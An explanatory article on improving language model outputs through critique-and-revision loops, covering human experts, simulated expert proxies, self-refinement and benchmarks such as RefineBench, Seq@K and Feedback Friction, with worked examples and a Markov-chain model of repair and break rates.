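# Improving Language Model Outputs with Written Critiques from People and from Simulated People

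## How the feedback loop works

A large language model writes text in answer to a request, and its first answer is often usable but not good. One way to improve it is to have somebody write down what is wrong, as an editor would, and have the model write a new version using those comments. Chatbot users often ask for revisions. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *RefineBench* that about 10% of the 159,134 queries in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, asked for some kind of revision.

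A language model called the refiner writes a draft. A critic, who may be a person or a model, then writes a critique that identifies faults or asks for changes, and the refiner revises the draft in response. One critique and the revision that follows it make a round. The expert is the person whose judgement the text finally has to satisfy, such as the lawyer who will sign a letter. Experts have little time, so developers often use a human proxy as the critic. A human proxy is a language model that gives feedback in place of a particular person or kind of person.

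A judge scores a text or picks the better of two, without suggesting changes. It often works from a rubric, a written list of criteria. In RefineBench, a test set of 1,000 problems, the rubric for each problem is a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 acts as the judge and answers them. One model can be refiner, critic and judge at once, as in some of the best-known experiments.

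### The loop as an algorithm

Let $x$ be the task, $y_t$ the draft after $t$ rounds, $f_t$ the critique of that draft, $R$ the refiner and $C$ the critic. The loop runs as follows.

1. The refiner writes a first draft, $y_0 = R(x)$. Set $t = 0$.
2. The critic reads the task and the current draft and writes a critique, $f_t = C(x, y_t)$.
3. If the stopping rule holds, the loop ends and returns $y_t$.
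4. Otherwise the refiner writes $y_{t+1} = R(x, y_0, f_0, \dots, y_t, f_t)$, $t$ goes up by one, and the loop returns to step 2.

The refiner's parameters stay fixed throughout, so it can use a critique only while the critique is in its prompt, and it retains nothing after the conversation ends. Step 4 therefore passes along the whole history rather than just the latest comment, because a refiner that no longer has the first critique in its prompt can undo the first repair while making the third. As a result, the prompt grows with every round.

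The history also distinguishes the loop from asking for several drafts and keeping the best. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. Under independent sampling, each attempt comes from the distribution $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$, so the fifth draft does not depend on the first four. Under sequential feedback, attempt $t$ comes from $\pi(\cdot \mid x, H_{t-1})$, where $H_{t-1}$ holds every earlier attempt and the feedback on it. The paper's measure, also called Seq@K, is the share of tasks a model solves within K attempts when it receives feedback after each failure.

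Stopping rules vary more than other parts of the loop. Yen and colleagues stop as soon as a checker passes the draft. For an essay or a piece of advice, there usually isn't a checker, so the loop runs for a fixed number of rounds or until the critic has no more complaints. Letting the refiner decide when to stop works badly. When Lee and colleagues did so, most models stopped around the third or fourth turn. By then, none of them had fully satisfied the checklist on even a third of the problems.

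### One draft and two critics

An invented example shows the loop at work. A gardener writes that the lower leaves of her potted tomato plants are turning yellow, and asks what to do. The refiner's draft reads:

> Yellow lower leaves usually mean the plant lacks nitrogen. You can feed your tomatoes a balanced fertiliser once a week, water them every day, and remove the yellow leaves.

The expert here is a grower who has run a nursery for thirty years. Her critique is short: people with yellow tomatoes in pots are mostly overwatering them already, fertiliser does a waterlogged plant no good, so have the woman feel the soil before she does anything else. The refiner revises:

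> Before feeding anything, I'd check the soil with a finger. If it is wet two inches down, I'd stop watering until it dries and not add fertiliser. If the moisture seems right, the plant may be short of nitrogen, and a weekly feed will help.

In the second round, the grower approves of the order but wants the answer to open by saying that a couple of yellow leaves at the very bottom of a fruiting plant are normal, because the gardener may not have a problem at all. The second revision begins, "If only the lowest two or three leaves have turned and the plant is fruiting, do nothing."

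Now give the same first draft to a proxy, a language model with the instruction to respond as an experienced tomato grower. It calls the advice sound but thin, and asks for other possible causes, a specific fertiliser and a word of reassurance. The refiner obliges:

> Seeing your plants turn yellow is worrying, but you can usually fix it. The most common cause is a lack of nitrogen, so I suggest using a 5-5-5 fertiliser weekly and watering every day. Yellowing between the veins suggests a lack of magnesium, and brown spots with rings suggest early blight.

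The proxy's second critique is warmer. It asks for headings and a closing line on when to visit a nursery, and it gets both.

The proxy's requests were all reasonable and the refiner carried them out, but the final text still includes advice to water daily, even though the owner's pot is waterlogged. The proxy based its requests on what a complete answer looks like, rather than on what tends to go wrong for people who ask this question, as the expert did. A judge with a rubric for coverage and tone could well prefer the proxy's version. A real proxy might have caught the watering error, and one invented case can't show how often it would.

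Some evidence suggests the pattern is real, though. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) compared reviews of scientific work by people with reviews by Gemma, Google's family of open models, with and without an instruction to review as an expert. On the study's measure of argument depth, the human reviewers scored 1.58 and the uninstructed model 1.77. With the instruction, the model scored 2.96, further from the people it was meant to resemble. Its rate of high-order criticism rose only from 0.38 to 0.41, compared with 0.45 for the humans. The instruction mostly made the criticisms more elaborate and did much less to change what the model criticised.

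### From human comments to Self-Refine

In early work, people wrote the critiques. For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) had InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, summarise 100 posts from the discussion site Reddit. They wrote a comment on each summary and had the model produce 20 revisions. They kept the revision whose meaning was closest to the comment's, as scored by a numerical similarity measure, reasoning that a comment often describes the text its writer would like to see. Human evaluators preferred the chosen revisions to the first summaries 67% of the time. The revisions took up at least one point from the comment in 72% of cases, compared with 15% when the model revised without seeing the comment. The gain therefore depended on what the comments said and did not come merely from a second attempt.

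The team wanted to use the revisions as training data, and a separate body of research covers that use of critiques. Their method needed what was then a very large model. On a toy task of removing specified offensive words from a sentence, models with about 175 billion parameters succeeded slightly more than a third of the time, while all the smaller models succeeded less than 9% of the time.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to write critiques, using a large set of human-written ones. They distinguished conditional refinement, in which the model revises an answer using a critique, from direct refinement, in which it is told to improve the answer without one. In one example, a summary set a story in a medieval kingdom, the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game, and the revision put the kingdom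 in Minecraft. Large models could improve their summaries more with their own critiques than through direct refinement, provided the researchers sampled several critiques and kept a good one. Small models did not improve.

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, then dropped the training. Self-Refine is the standard example of self-refinement, a loop in which the same model is both refiner and critic. It uses three prompts, for drafting, criticising and revising, each with a few worked examples. The examples steer the model towards critiques that are "actionable" (they name a change that would probably help) and "specific" (they point at particular words in the draft). One such critique, of a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to $n$ one at a time, is that the program's loop is slow and could be replaced by the formula $n(n+1)/2$. Self-Refine ran for at most four rounds.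 It normally returned the last draft, but for tasks where quality could go down as well as up, such as inventing acronyms, it returned the draft that the critic had scored highest.

The experiments covered seven tasks and three models, GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, all long since superseded. These are the results for GPT-4, in per cent:

| Task | What the score counts | One draft | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
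| Reversing a review's sentiment | Model judge's preference | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Replying in a dialogue | Model judge's preference | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Inventing an acronym | Model judge's preference | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code readable | Well-named variables, as counted by a model | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Writing a sentence with 20 to 30 given concepts | Concepts covered | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Speeding up code | Programs optimised | 27.3 | 36.0 |
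| Grade-school mathematics | Problems solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

Madaan and colleagues report an average improvement of about 20 percentage points. The 21 gains behind that claim average 18.7 points, with model averages ranging from 13.5 for GPT-3.5 to 25.0 for GPT-4. These averages combine different kinds of scores. A preference score is the share of comparisons that a text wins, so the 49-point gain in dialogue means that the judge picked the revised reply three times in four, not that the replies became 50% better. In four of the seven tasks, a language model, mostly GPT-4, did the scoring.

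The researchers compared outputs blind on 150 examples per dataset for three of the preference tasks. They favoured the revised text by 75% to 21% for sentiment, 48% to 20% for dialogue and 45% to 12% for acronyms, and called the rest ties. GPT-4's preferences matched theirs 68% to 82% of the time. This agreement between people and GPT-4 is fairly convincing evidence of the direction of the effect. The size of the average gain is much less certain, since it depends on how each comparison treated ties and on who was judging.

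Most of the gain came early. Over three rounds, coverage in the concept task (averaged across models) rose from 29.0 to 40.3, then 46.7, then 49.7. Mathematics scores barely improved because the critic could not find the mistakes, and on 94% of the problems ChatGPT's critique was that everything looked good. Madaan and colleagues read 35 failed cases in code and mathematics and traced 33% to a critique that put the error in the wrong place, 61% to one that proposed the wrong fix, and only 6% to a refiner that applied good feedback incorrectly.

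Within months, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) raised a sharper objection in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They noticed that Self-Refine's critique prompt for the concept task described the requirements more fully than its drafting prompt, so the critic was supplying instructions that the refiner should have had from the start. When they put those instructions in the drafting prompt, the first draft scored 81.8 and self-refinement lowered the score to 75.1. On grade-school mathematics, two rounds of self-correction lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 95.5% to 89.0%. A survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), found no earlier work in which feedback from a prompted model alone had succeeded on general tasks, but reliable outside feedback did help.

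Newer models still gain little from refining their own answers. Lee and colleagues tested 34 of them in late 2025. Over five turns of self-refinement, the share of problems fully solved rose from 29.5% to 31.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 27.5% to 29.1% for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 20.8% on its own, but to 98.4% when each turn included a list of the checklist items it had missed. That last figure overstates how well the loop works, because the feedback came straight from the marking scheme, but it does show that the weakness is in finding the faults.

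### Where the critique comes from

Self-refinement is limited because the critic has no information that the refiner lacked. The critic can catch an oversight, such as a required word missing from a sentence, but if the refiner wrongly treats yellow leaves as a sign that a plant needs more water, the critic will too. A human critic can add facts and preferences from outside the model. How much a proxy can add depends on what information its designers give it.

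A proxy may run on the same model as the refiner. In Yen and colleagues' experiments, the critic uses either the refiner's model or a different one. It sometimes sees the grading rubric, which is privileged information, meaning that the critic has it and the refiner does not. A proxy might also get a description of the expert or a file of her past comments. If it runs on the refiner's model and gets only a line telling it to act as an experienced grower, it is hard to say how this differs from self-refinement.

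Developers use proxies anyway because the alternative is slow and expensive. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal, 2026), which describes a Microsoft project on financial briefs, reports that specialists can take months to write reference answers. Specialists in the project instead gave only critiques, by answering a few questions that take under five minutes per query. Even so, collecting 3,853 critiques on 520 queries required 411 finance professionals. At the full five minutes each, those critiques would take about 320 hours of professional time, and every further round would need more. In Lee and colleagues' guided setting, by contrast, having GPT-4.1 check a model's answers to provide feedback took 23 seconds and cost under three cents per problem.

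### Why words carry more than a score

A mark out of ten would take experts even less time, but it gives the refiner no direction. *STRIDE* (2026) formally describes scoring as a many-to-one map from long texts to single numbers, so two drafts with entirely different faults can receive the same score. The tomato answer that would overwater the plant and a correct one that rambles might both get six, and the refiner cannot tell from the score which one it wrote. Scores lose the most information when the verdict is mixed. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) gives the example "Good start, but the code can be more efficient", which contains something to keep and something to change, and which a score would reduce to a middling number.

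*LILO* (2025) compared written feedback with numerical ratings and pairwise choices in a related field, Bayesian optimisation, where an algorithm uses past results to choose the next experiment. Across ten test problems, one written message per trial did as well as the other two kinds of feedback or better, since a message can convey which outcomes matter and in which direction. The numerical methods caught up as trials accumulated. This suggests that written feedback helps most when there will be only a few pieces of it, as when an expert has just half an hour to spare.

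A critique can also be as uninformative as a score. When Madaan and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's specific critiques with generic ones in the sentiment task, the result fell from 43.2 to 31.2. With no critique, it fell to 0. In code optimisation the result fell far less, from 27.5 to 26.0 with generic critiques and to 24.8 with none.

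## What a critique has to tell the model

The grower's comment on the tomato draft worked because it raised overwatering, which the refiner had not taken into account. She could have reacted in other ways, and each would have given the refiner a different amount to work with:

- "This answer is wrong."
- "The trouble is in the second sentence."
- "Take out the advice to water every day."
- "The answer should have her check whether the soil is wet before it recommends anything."

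If a critique only reports failure, the refiner can't tell which sentence is at fault. Pointing to the second sentence narrows the search, but that sentence also contains advice to use fertiliser and remove leaves, so the refiner could still change the wrong part. The instruction to delete fixes one piece of advice but may leave the fertiliser recommendation in place. The last comment gives a criterion, so the refiner has to work out the new wording itself, but it can also apply the criterion to advice the grower never mentioned.

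### How feedback narrows the search

*Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple calculation to explain why these differences matter. Suppose a correct solution has $L$ steps and the model picks each step from $|S|$ options. If the model learns only that its solution failed, it may in the worst case have to try on the order of $|S|^L$ sequences. If the critic points out the first wrong step, the model can keep the steps before it and try alternatives for that one, which takes on the order of $|S| \times L$ attempts over the whole solution. If the critic also supplies the right step, about $L$ attempts are enough. With ten options and six steps, these come to a million, sixty and six attempts.

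Their experiment used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which they had already trained on mathematics by rewarding correct answers. It still failed all four tries on 29% of its training questions. The researchers gave the model its failed solutions with feedback and asked it to revise them. It corrected its solutions to 7.05% of these questions when told only that the solution was incorrect, and 6.88% when also given the correct final answer. With a step-by-step critique written by a model, it corrected 55.37%, even though only 60% of those critiques were valid.

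The correct answer added nothing, which is surprising because one would expect the model at least to copy it. But a final answer doesn't show which step went wrong, so Zhang and colleagues put it in the same class as feedback that only reports failure, with a worst case of $|S|^L$. This explanation fits mathematics best, because a flawed proof has a first wrong step. An essay or a piece of advice often doesn't, so the critic's knowledge of the criteria matters more there.

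### Knowing the criteria

RefineBench, published by Lee and colleagues at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, covers both kinds of task. About a third of its problems are mathematics, and others are essay questions from South Korean university admissions tests and the California Bar Exam. Most problems came with a reference answer but no marking scheme, so the researchers had models draft a checklist from the answer and then edited it by hand. Specialists with doctorates approved 96.1% of the 854 checklist items they reviewed, and the judge's verdicts agreed with human ones 90% of the time.

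A problem counts as solved only if a draft satisfies every item. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first drafts solved under a third of the problems, even though they satisfied 72.5% of the items on average.

In guided refinement, where the refiner learns which items it missed, "Does the response accurately…?" becomes "The response should accurately…". The refiner therefore gets criteria, without locations or proposed fixes. The researchers also tried an intermediate condition with two models, in which the refiner saw the whole checklist but not which items it had failed. These are the percentages of problems solved after five turns:

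| What the refiner receives | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| A request to improve the answer if it can | 4.6 | 31.3 |
| The whole checklist, unmarked | 48.2 | 75.8 |
| The items its last answer failed | 69.7 | 94.7 |

For both models, the unmarked checklist closes about two-thirds of the gap between refining alone and refining with a marker's help. The models mainly lacked the standard, and once they had it they could find many of the faults themselves.

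Only 11 of the 34 models finished above 90% under guided refinement, so Lee and colleagues are generous in describing proprietary and large open models as near-perfect. GPT-5 reached 79.0%, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, reached 30.1%. Some models evidently need more than a list of unmet criteria, or can't satisfy a criterion even when they know it.

The researchers also tried giving feedback on only half of each checklist. The refiners fixed the items in the feedback but struggled with the rest, so any fault that a proxy overlooks is likely to stay in the text.

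### Seq@K and its types of feedback

Yen and colleagues vary the feedback more finely, and on newer models, in their October 2026 work on Seq@K. Their starting point is Pass@K, the usual measure for repeated attempts. Take $N$ tasks, where $x_i$ is the prompt for task $i$, and let $V_i(y)$ be 1 if attempt $y$ passes the checker for that task and 0 if it fails. Then

$$\text{Pass@}K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{Y_{i,1},\dots,Y_{i,K}\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x_i)}\left[\max_{1\le t\le K}V_i(Y_{i,t})\right].$$

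In words, the model makes $K$ independent attempts, the maximum is 1 if any of them passes, and Pass@K is the expected share of tasks with at least one pass. Seq@K has the same form but draws the attempts differently:

$$\text{Seq@}K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{\tau_i\sim P^{(K)}_{m,i}}\left[\max_{1\le t\le K}V_i(Y_{i,t})\right].$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the whole run on task $i$, including the feedback after each failure. The distribution $P$ of possible runs depends on $m$, the type of feedback, so a Seq@K score means little unless the type is known. The study covers 16 models and seven benchmarks, with three main types:

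- Binary feedback is a notice that the attempt failed.
- Raw checker output shows what the checker found, such as failed software tests or a verdict on each item of a rubric.
- A model critic, with or without sight of the rubric, writes comments, either as instructions ("directive") or as probing questions ("Socratic").

A model's gain from more independent attempts is a poor predictor of its gain from feedback. Across 26 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the correlation between the two gains was −0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.47 to +0.31. This matters when choosing a refiner. With ten trial tasks, refiners chosen by Seq@3 later solved 96.8% of the tasks in HumanEval Pro, a programming benchmark, when they received details of failed tests. Those chosen by Pass@5 solved 70.8%, and their trials cost more.

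### A critic with the rubric and one without

The most informative comparison uses tasks from the CLBench DKR benchmark that depend on specialised knowledge. Each task gives the refiner a role with particular rules, and an answer passes only if it meets the full rubric. In one task, the refiner is a strength-training coach for women, and a user who plays on a men's netball team asks for a chest workout. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused, as the rubric required. But the rubric also required the refusal to state the user's gender as the reason, and a critic who hadn't seen the rubric would have had trouble guessing that.

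Yen and colleagues ran five models on 30 such tasks each. They took the criteria that the first attempt failed and measured how many of them the best later attempt satisfied, where "best" means satisfying the most criteria. The results, in per cent, are:

| Refiner | Independent retries | Failure notice | Critic without rubric | Critic with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 37.2 | 36.9 | 26.0 | 77.1 |
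| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.1 | 33.9 | 44.0 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.8 | 28.5 | 42.0 | 69.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.4 | 39.7 | 37.4 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 37.9 | 34.8 | 30.7 | 72.2 |
| All five | 36.5 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 73.8 |

Independent retries repair over a third of the failed criteria because answers vary, and the best of several will satisfy some criteria that the first one missed. The other conditions have to beat that figure to show any benefit from feedback, and neither the failure notice nor the critic without the rubric beat it overall. The notice came out 2.1 points below independent retries, but the interval runs from 11.5 below to 5.8 above, so a modest benefit is still possible. The critic without the rubric seems to have helped Gemini and DeepSeek and hurt Opus and Qwen, but with one run of 30 tasks per model these differences could easily be noise.

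All the critics without the rubric asked Socratic questions. The critic with the rubric did the same for three of the models but gave Opus and GPT-5.2 directive comments. This difference in style can't explain the result, because the three models that got Socratic questions in both conditions still repaired more of their outputs when the critic had the rubric, with repair rates rising by 28 to 42 points.

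### When a failure notice is enough

Programming is the exception. Yen and colleagues gave four models up to five attempts at the problems in MBPP Pro and HumanEval Pro. The table shows the percentage solved, with MBPP Pro first in each cell:

| Refiner | Independent attempts | Failure notice | Details of failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7 / 35.8 | 80.7 / 61.7 | 98.5 / 97.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6 / 25.0 | 62.2 / 33.3 | 97.8 / 89.2 |
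| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.3 / 34.2 | 58.5 / 37.5 | 77.0 / 57.5 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 45.2 / 32.5 | 48.1 / 32.5 | 67.4 / 45.8 |

Being told only that the code had failed raised Sonnet 4.6's score by 17 points on one benchmark and 26 on the other, but raised DeepSeek's and Qwen's scores by at most 3.3 points. Yen and colleagues explain that Sonnet can work out on its own why its program failed. A programming problem usually states what the code should do, so a strong refiner told that there is a bug has enough information to look for it. Being told only that the coach's refusal has failed is much less useful, because the failure doesn't indicate the missing reason.

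Fifteen of the original 100 programming problems were faulty in a way that illustrates the same point. Their tests called a function that the prompt never named, so a refiner could pass only by guessing the name or reading it in the feedback. The researchers left these problems out of the table. On one of them, after a failed test showed the name, Sonnet renamed its function and passed on its second attempt. Qwen3 Coder Flash got the same feedback but kept the old name, even on its fourth attempt, when it remarked on the mismatch.

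### Does the critic give away the test?

A critic who has read the marking scheme can pass parts of it on to the model, so the objection to Claude Opus 4.1's 98.4% on RefineBench applies to these results too. One RefineBench biology question asks which of eight groupings of species and traits are correct, and one of its checklist items contains the answer, "1, 4, and 8". A refiner that fails this item receives it as feedback. Yen and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with raw checker output, which shows the refiner part of what the checker will grade.

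Given this objection, the 73.8% doesn't show that the refiners became better at the tasks, or that a reader without the rubric would prefer their revisions. It also doesn't predict how well an ordinary proxy would do, because an ordinary proxy has no rubric to consult. People who train models on critiques face the same difficulty, and some have removed the privileged information to see how much it contributes.

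But the objection doesn't undermine the comparison between the critics. Without the rubric, capable language models read the task and the draft and wrote long comments, yet those comments repaired no more than starting over did. With the rubric, the repair rate doubled. The critics had lacked knowledge of the standard, which better prose or closer reading would not have supplied. Disclosing the standard also isn't cheating when the critic is a real expert. A lawyer who comments that a letter must mention the filing deadline is giving away part of her test, and that's why her comment is useful.

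A proxy is therefore of little use when it lacks the criteria the expert would apply. Sometimes it may already have many of them. On RefineBench's law questions, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points from refining its own answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, well above their gains on the benchmark as a whole. A plausible reason is that the standards for bar exam essays are widely published and so appear in the models' training data. A particular expert's preferences are less likely to appear there, and a developer who wants a proxy to apply them will have to supply them another way.

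### Feedback that the refiner does not use

A model can fail to use good feedback. In the programming tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to the attempt that had just failed, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and none for Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

Other revisions change the text without addressing the critique. In one task, the refiner advises on side jobs and must decline questions on other subjects. When a user asked whether AI had made painting irrelevant, GPT-5.2 answered and was told it should have declined. It still argued that painting matters in all five attempts, changing only the side job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to commissions. Gemini 3 Flash received the same kind of feedback, added the refusal on its third attempt, and passed on its fourth.

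To find out how common this is, Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 label 842 revisions from the programming, instruction-following and domain-knowledge tasks. For each, Claude listed the changes the feedback requested and decided whether the revision made them, quoting the new text as evidence. It did not see which model had written the revision or whether the revision had passed.

By this count, 22% of revisions met none of the feedback, 34% met some and 44% met all of it. A model assigned these labels, and no one checked them against a human standard. A second model, Claude Sonnet, agreed with 80% of the labels in a sample of 165, and agreed least often on the domain-knowledge tasks. The percentages cover only the 842 revisions whose feedback contained at least one valid request. Another 131 were excluded because their feedback contained none, for instance because a test contradicted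 the prompt.

Revisions that met none of the feedback almost never passed, but many that met all of it also failed, because they broke a criterion that the previous attempt had satisfied. In one domain-knowledge task, GPT-5.2 had to review a podcast for ethical problems, with GPT-5.2 also serving as the critic. The review had to meet 18 requirements. The first attempt failed requirements 4, 8, 11 and 16. The second failed 8, 11 and 16, the third 4 and 16, and the fourth only 4. The fifth fixed requirement 4 but proposed rewrites for material it should have left alone, which broke requirement 11 again, and the run ended without a pass.

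Such breakages are rare for any single criterion. With the rubric-aware critic, the best later attempts failed 2.1% of the criteria that the first attempts had met. But these tasks require a response to meet every criterion. If each of 18 satisfied criteria had an independent 2% chance of failing after a revision, about three in ten revisions would fail at least one of them.

Having the critic list what to keep as well as what to change may help, but it does not fully prevent revisions from breaking what was already right. On the instruction-following tasks, the raw feedback included a pass or fail verdict on every item, and revisions still broke items that had passed.

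Replacing the earlier attempts with a summary, which developers may do to keep the prompt short, can do similar damage. Yen and colleagues compared 2,520 pairs of runs that differed only in this respect. Summarising lowered the success rate by 14.4 points on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, by 7.2 on research reports and by 6.1 on the domain-knowledge tasks. On instruction following and programming, the change was between −0.5 and +1.8 points. One possible explanation, which the study did not test, is that the latest failed test contains most of what is needed to fix a program, whereas a medical answer depends on wording that a summary drops.

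## How well models act on critiques over several rounds

Even with a sound critique, the refiner must know how to make the change and must leave the rest of the draft intact. Fewer than half of the 842 revisions that Yen and colleagues had labelled satisfied all of the feedback. Further rounds might fix what a single revision misses.

### Feedback Friction

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave refiners up to ten rounds under very favourable conditions. The critic, GPT-4.1 mini, saw the correct answer, all earlier attempts and, for some tasks, a worked solution. It was asked to explain which step was wrong and how to fix it without revealing the answer, and a filter masked the answer if the critic included it anyway. The refiners were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, a mode in which the model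 reasons at length before it answers. The loop stopped at the first correct answer.

The nine tasks were competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), factual questions (TriviaQA and PopQA), exams across many subjects (MMLU and MMLU Pro), graduate-level science (GPQA), and two sets of five-digit multiplication problems, one in base 10 and one in base 16.

Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds, then more slowly. Jiang and colleagues compare the final scores with a target accuracy, which is what a refiner would reach if it incorporated all the feedback, allowing for faulty critiques. The refiners levelled off below this target. Even the best were 15% to 25% short on AIME and 3% to 8% short on GPQA. Both Claude models were nearly perfect on ordinary multiplication, but no model passed 20% on multiplication in base 16.

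Better critiques did help. With GPT-4.1 mini's comments, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA, 26.7 and 10.6 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. The GPQA score is less impressive than it looks because each question has four options, so a refiner that never repeated a rejected option would be right by its fourth attempt. On the MMLU tests, Jiang and colleagues found that refiners often stayed with one or two options round after round.

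To find out why questions remained unsolved, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini classify the two Claude models' failures on four tasks. It attributed between 62.8% and 100% of them to "feedback resistance", meaning that the model did not incorporate clear and accurate feedback, and at most 30.8% to bad critiques. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. The 100% figure comes partly from AIME, which has only 30 problems, so it describes only a few failures.

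"Resistance" also seems too broad a word for some of these cases. In one MMLU question, Llama 4 Scout answered that wheat was the crop that began the Third Agricultural Revolution. The critic's advice was to review the historical timeline and work out which cereal had been the catalyst, and Scout answered wheat again. A refiner that lacks this fact can't do much with that advice, and the rules barred the critic from supplying the fact. An expert in an ordinary loop would name the crop. This objection is weaker in mathematics, where a critique can explain the faulty step without giving the answer.

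### Explanations and remedies

Jiang and colleagues tested four explanations and found little support for any of them. Overconfidence did not explain the results, since a refiner's confidence in its first answer, measured by the probability it assigned to its own words, did not predict how much it would improve. Familiarity with the subject didn't explain them either, because on PopQA, Llama 3.3's accuracy showed no consistent relation to how many people view the Wikipedia pages on the questions' subjects. Longer calculations were not the cause, since Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit.

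The last explanation was that some questions are too hard for every model. Of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one Llama model never solved, only two went unsolved by all three. On AIME, it was 5 of 14, so difficulty could explain more of the failures there.

The researchers tried two remedies on the Llama 4 models. First they raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, starting at 0 and adding 0.15 each round. The answers became more varied but seldom more correct. Then they combined the rising temperature with a filter. In each round the refiner wrote 25 answers, and the program discarded any that repeated an earlier failure and picked one of the rest at random. Scores improved on both multiple-choice and open questions but still fell short of the target. Part of the gain on multiple-choice questions must come from elimination, since ruling out wrong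 options leaves fewer to choose from.

### Repair rates and break rates

Stopping at the first correct answer protects a refiner from a danger that most loops face. When nothing can confirm that a draft is right, the loop goes on revising good drafts and spoils some of them. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, model this as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. The state here is whether the draft is correct, and the model needs only three probabilities. The first draft is correct with probability $p_{\text{init}}$, a correct draft stays correct through a round with probability $p_{cc}$, and a round repairs a wrong draft with probability $p_{cw}$. Let $a_t$ be the share of drafts that are correct after $t$ rounds, with $a_0 = p_{\text{init}}$. The correct drafts after the next round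 are those that stayed correct plus those that the round repaired:

$$a_{t+1} = a_t\,p_{cc} + (1-a_t)\,p_{cw}.$$

Accuracy stops changing once $a_{t+1} = a_t$. Calling that value $a^*$ and solving for it gives

$$a^* = \frac{p_{cw}}{1-p_{cc}+p_{cw}}.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of the first drafts are correct, and that in each round 95% of correct drafts stay correct and the model corrects 20% of wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 50% to 57.5%, then 63.1%, then 67.3%, and approaches $0.20/(0.05+0.20)$, or 80%. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to 80% by $p_{cc}-p_{cw}=0.75$.

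The limit does not depend on $a_0$. With the same two rates, a refiner whose first drafts were 90% correct would also move toward 80%, getting worse each round. A round helps only if it repairs more drafts than it breaks, which requires $(1-a_t)\,p_{cw} > a_t\,(1-p_{cc})$. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 started at 95.5% on grade-school mathematics. Self-correction could have raised that score only if its repair rate had been more than 21 times its break rate, so the decline they found is not very surprising.

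The number of rounds determines whether the repair rate or the break rate matters more. In the invented example, doubling the repair rate to 40% gives 67.5% after one round and a limit of 88.9%. Cutting the break rate from 5% to 1% gives only 59.5% after one round but raises the limit to 95.2%. A critic that finds faults is therefore more useful for a single revision, while one that leaves good work alone is more useful over many rounds.

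### Levelling off when nothing breaks

In a loop that stops at success, like the one in *Feedback Friction*, correct answers can't break, so $p_{cc}=1$. The equation then becomes

$$1-a_t=(1-a_0)(1-p_{cw})^t,$$

and accuracy approaches 100% for any constant repair rate above zero. With the invented figures it would reach 94.6% after ten rounds and still be rising. An observed plateau must therefore mean that questions become harder to repair as the rounds pass, or that some were hardly repairable to begin with.

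An average curve cannot separate these two causes. Suppose that half of the wrong answers have a 50% chance of repair in every round and the other half have none. The repair rate among the remaining wrong answers is 25% in the first round, 16.7% in the second and 10% in the third. The rate falls because repaired answers leave the pool, even though the chance of repairing each remaining answer stays the same.

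*Feedback Friction* contains signs of both causes. Discarding repeated answers raised the scores, so refiners had been repeating wrong answers to some questions they could have solved. The base-16 results suggest that they couldn't have solved others even with a good critique.

### A critic trained on the revisions it brings about

Xie and colleagues tried to improve both rates by training the critic. The critic started as a copy of the refiner, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open programming model from Alibaba. They kept the refiner fixed (training it to use critiques is a separate approach).

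In the first stage, the researchers ran each draft program against its tests and gave the critic a hint based on the outcome, such as the error message. The critic wrote comments using the hint, and the researchers then trained it to write such comments without one. This training alone improved the results little. On CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, revisions based on the critic's comments fixed more drafts but also broke 38% of the correct ones.

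The second stage used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. For each draft the critic wrote eight critiques, the refiner made a revision from each, and a revision earned 1 if it passed all the tests and 0 if not. The training signal for critique $i$ was

$$A_i=\frac{R(y_i)-\mu_G}{\sigma_G},$$

where $R(y_i)$ is the reward for the revision made from that critique, and $\mu_G$ and $\sigma_G$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. A critique therefore counts as good if its revision did better than the others for the same draft. When all eight revisions pass or all fail, there is nothing to learn from.

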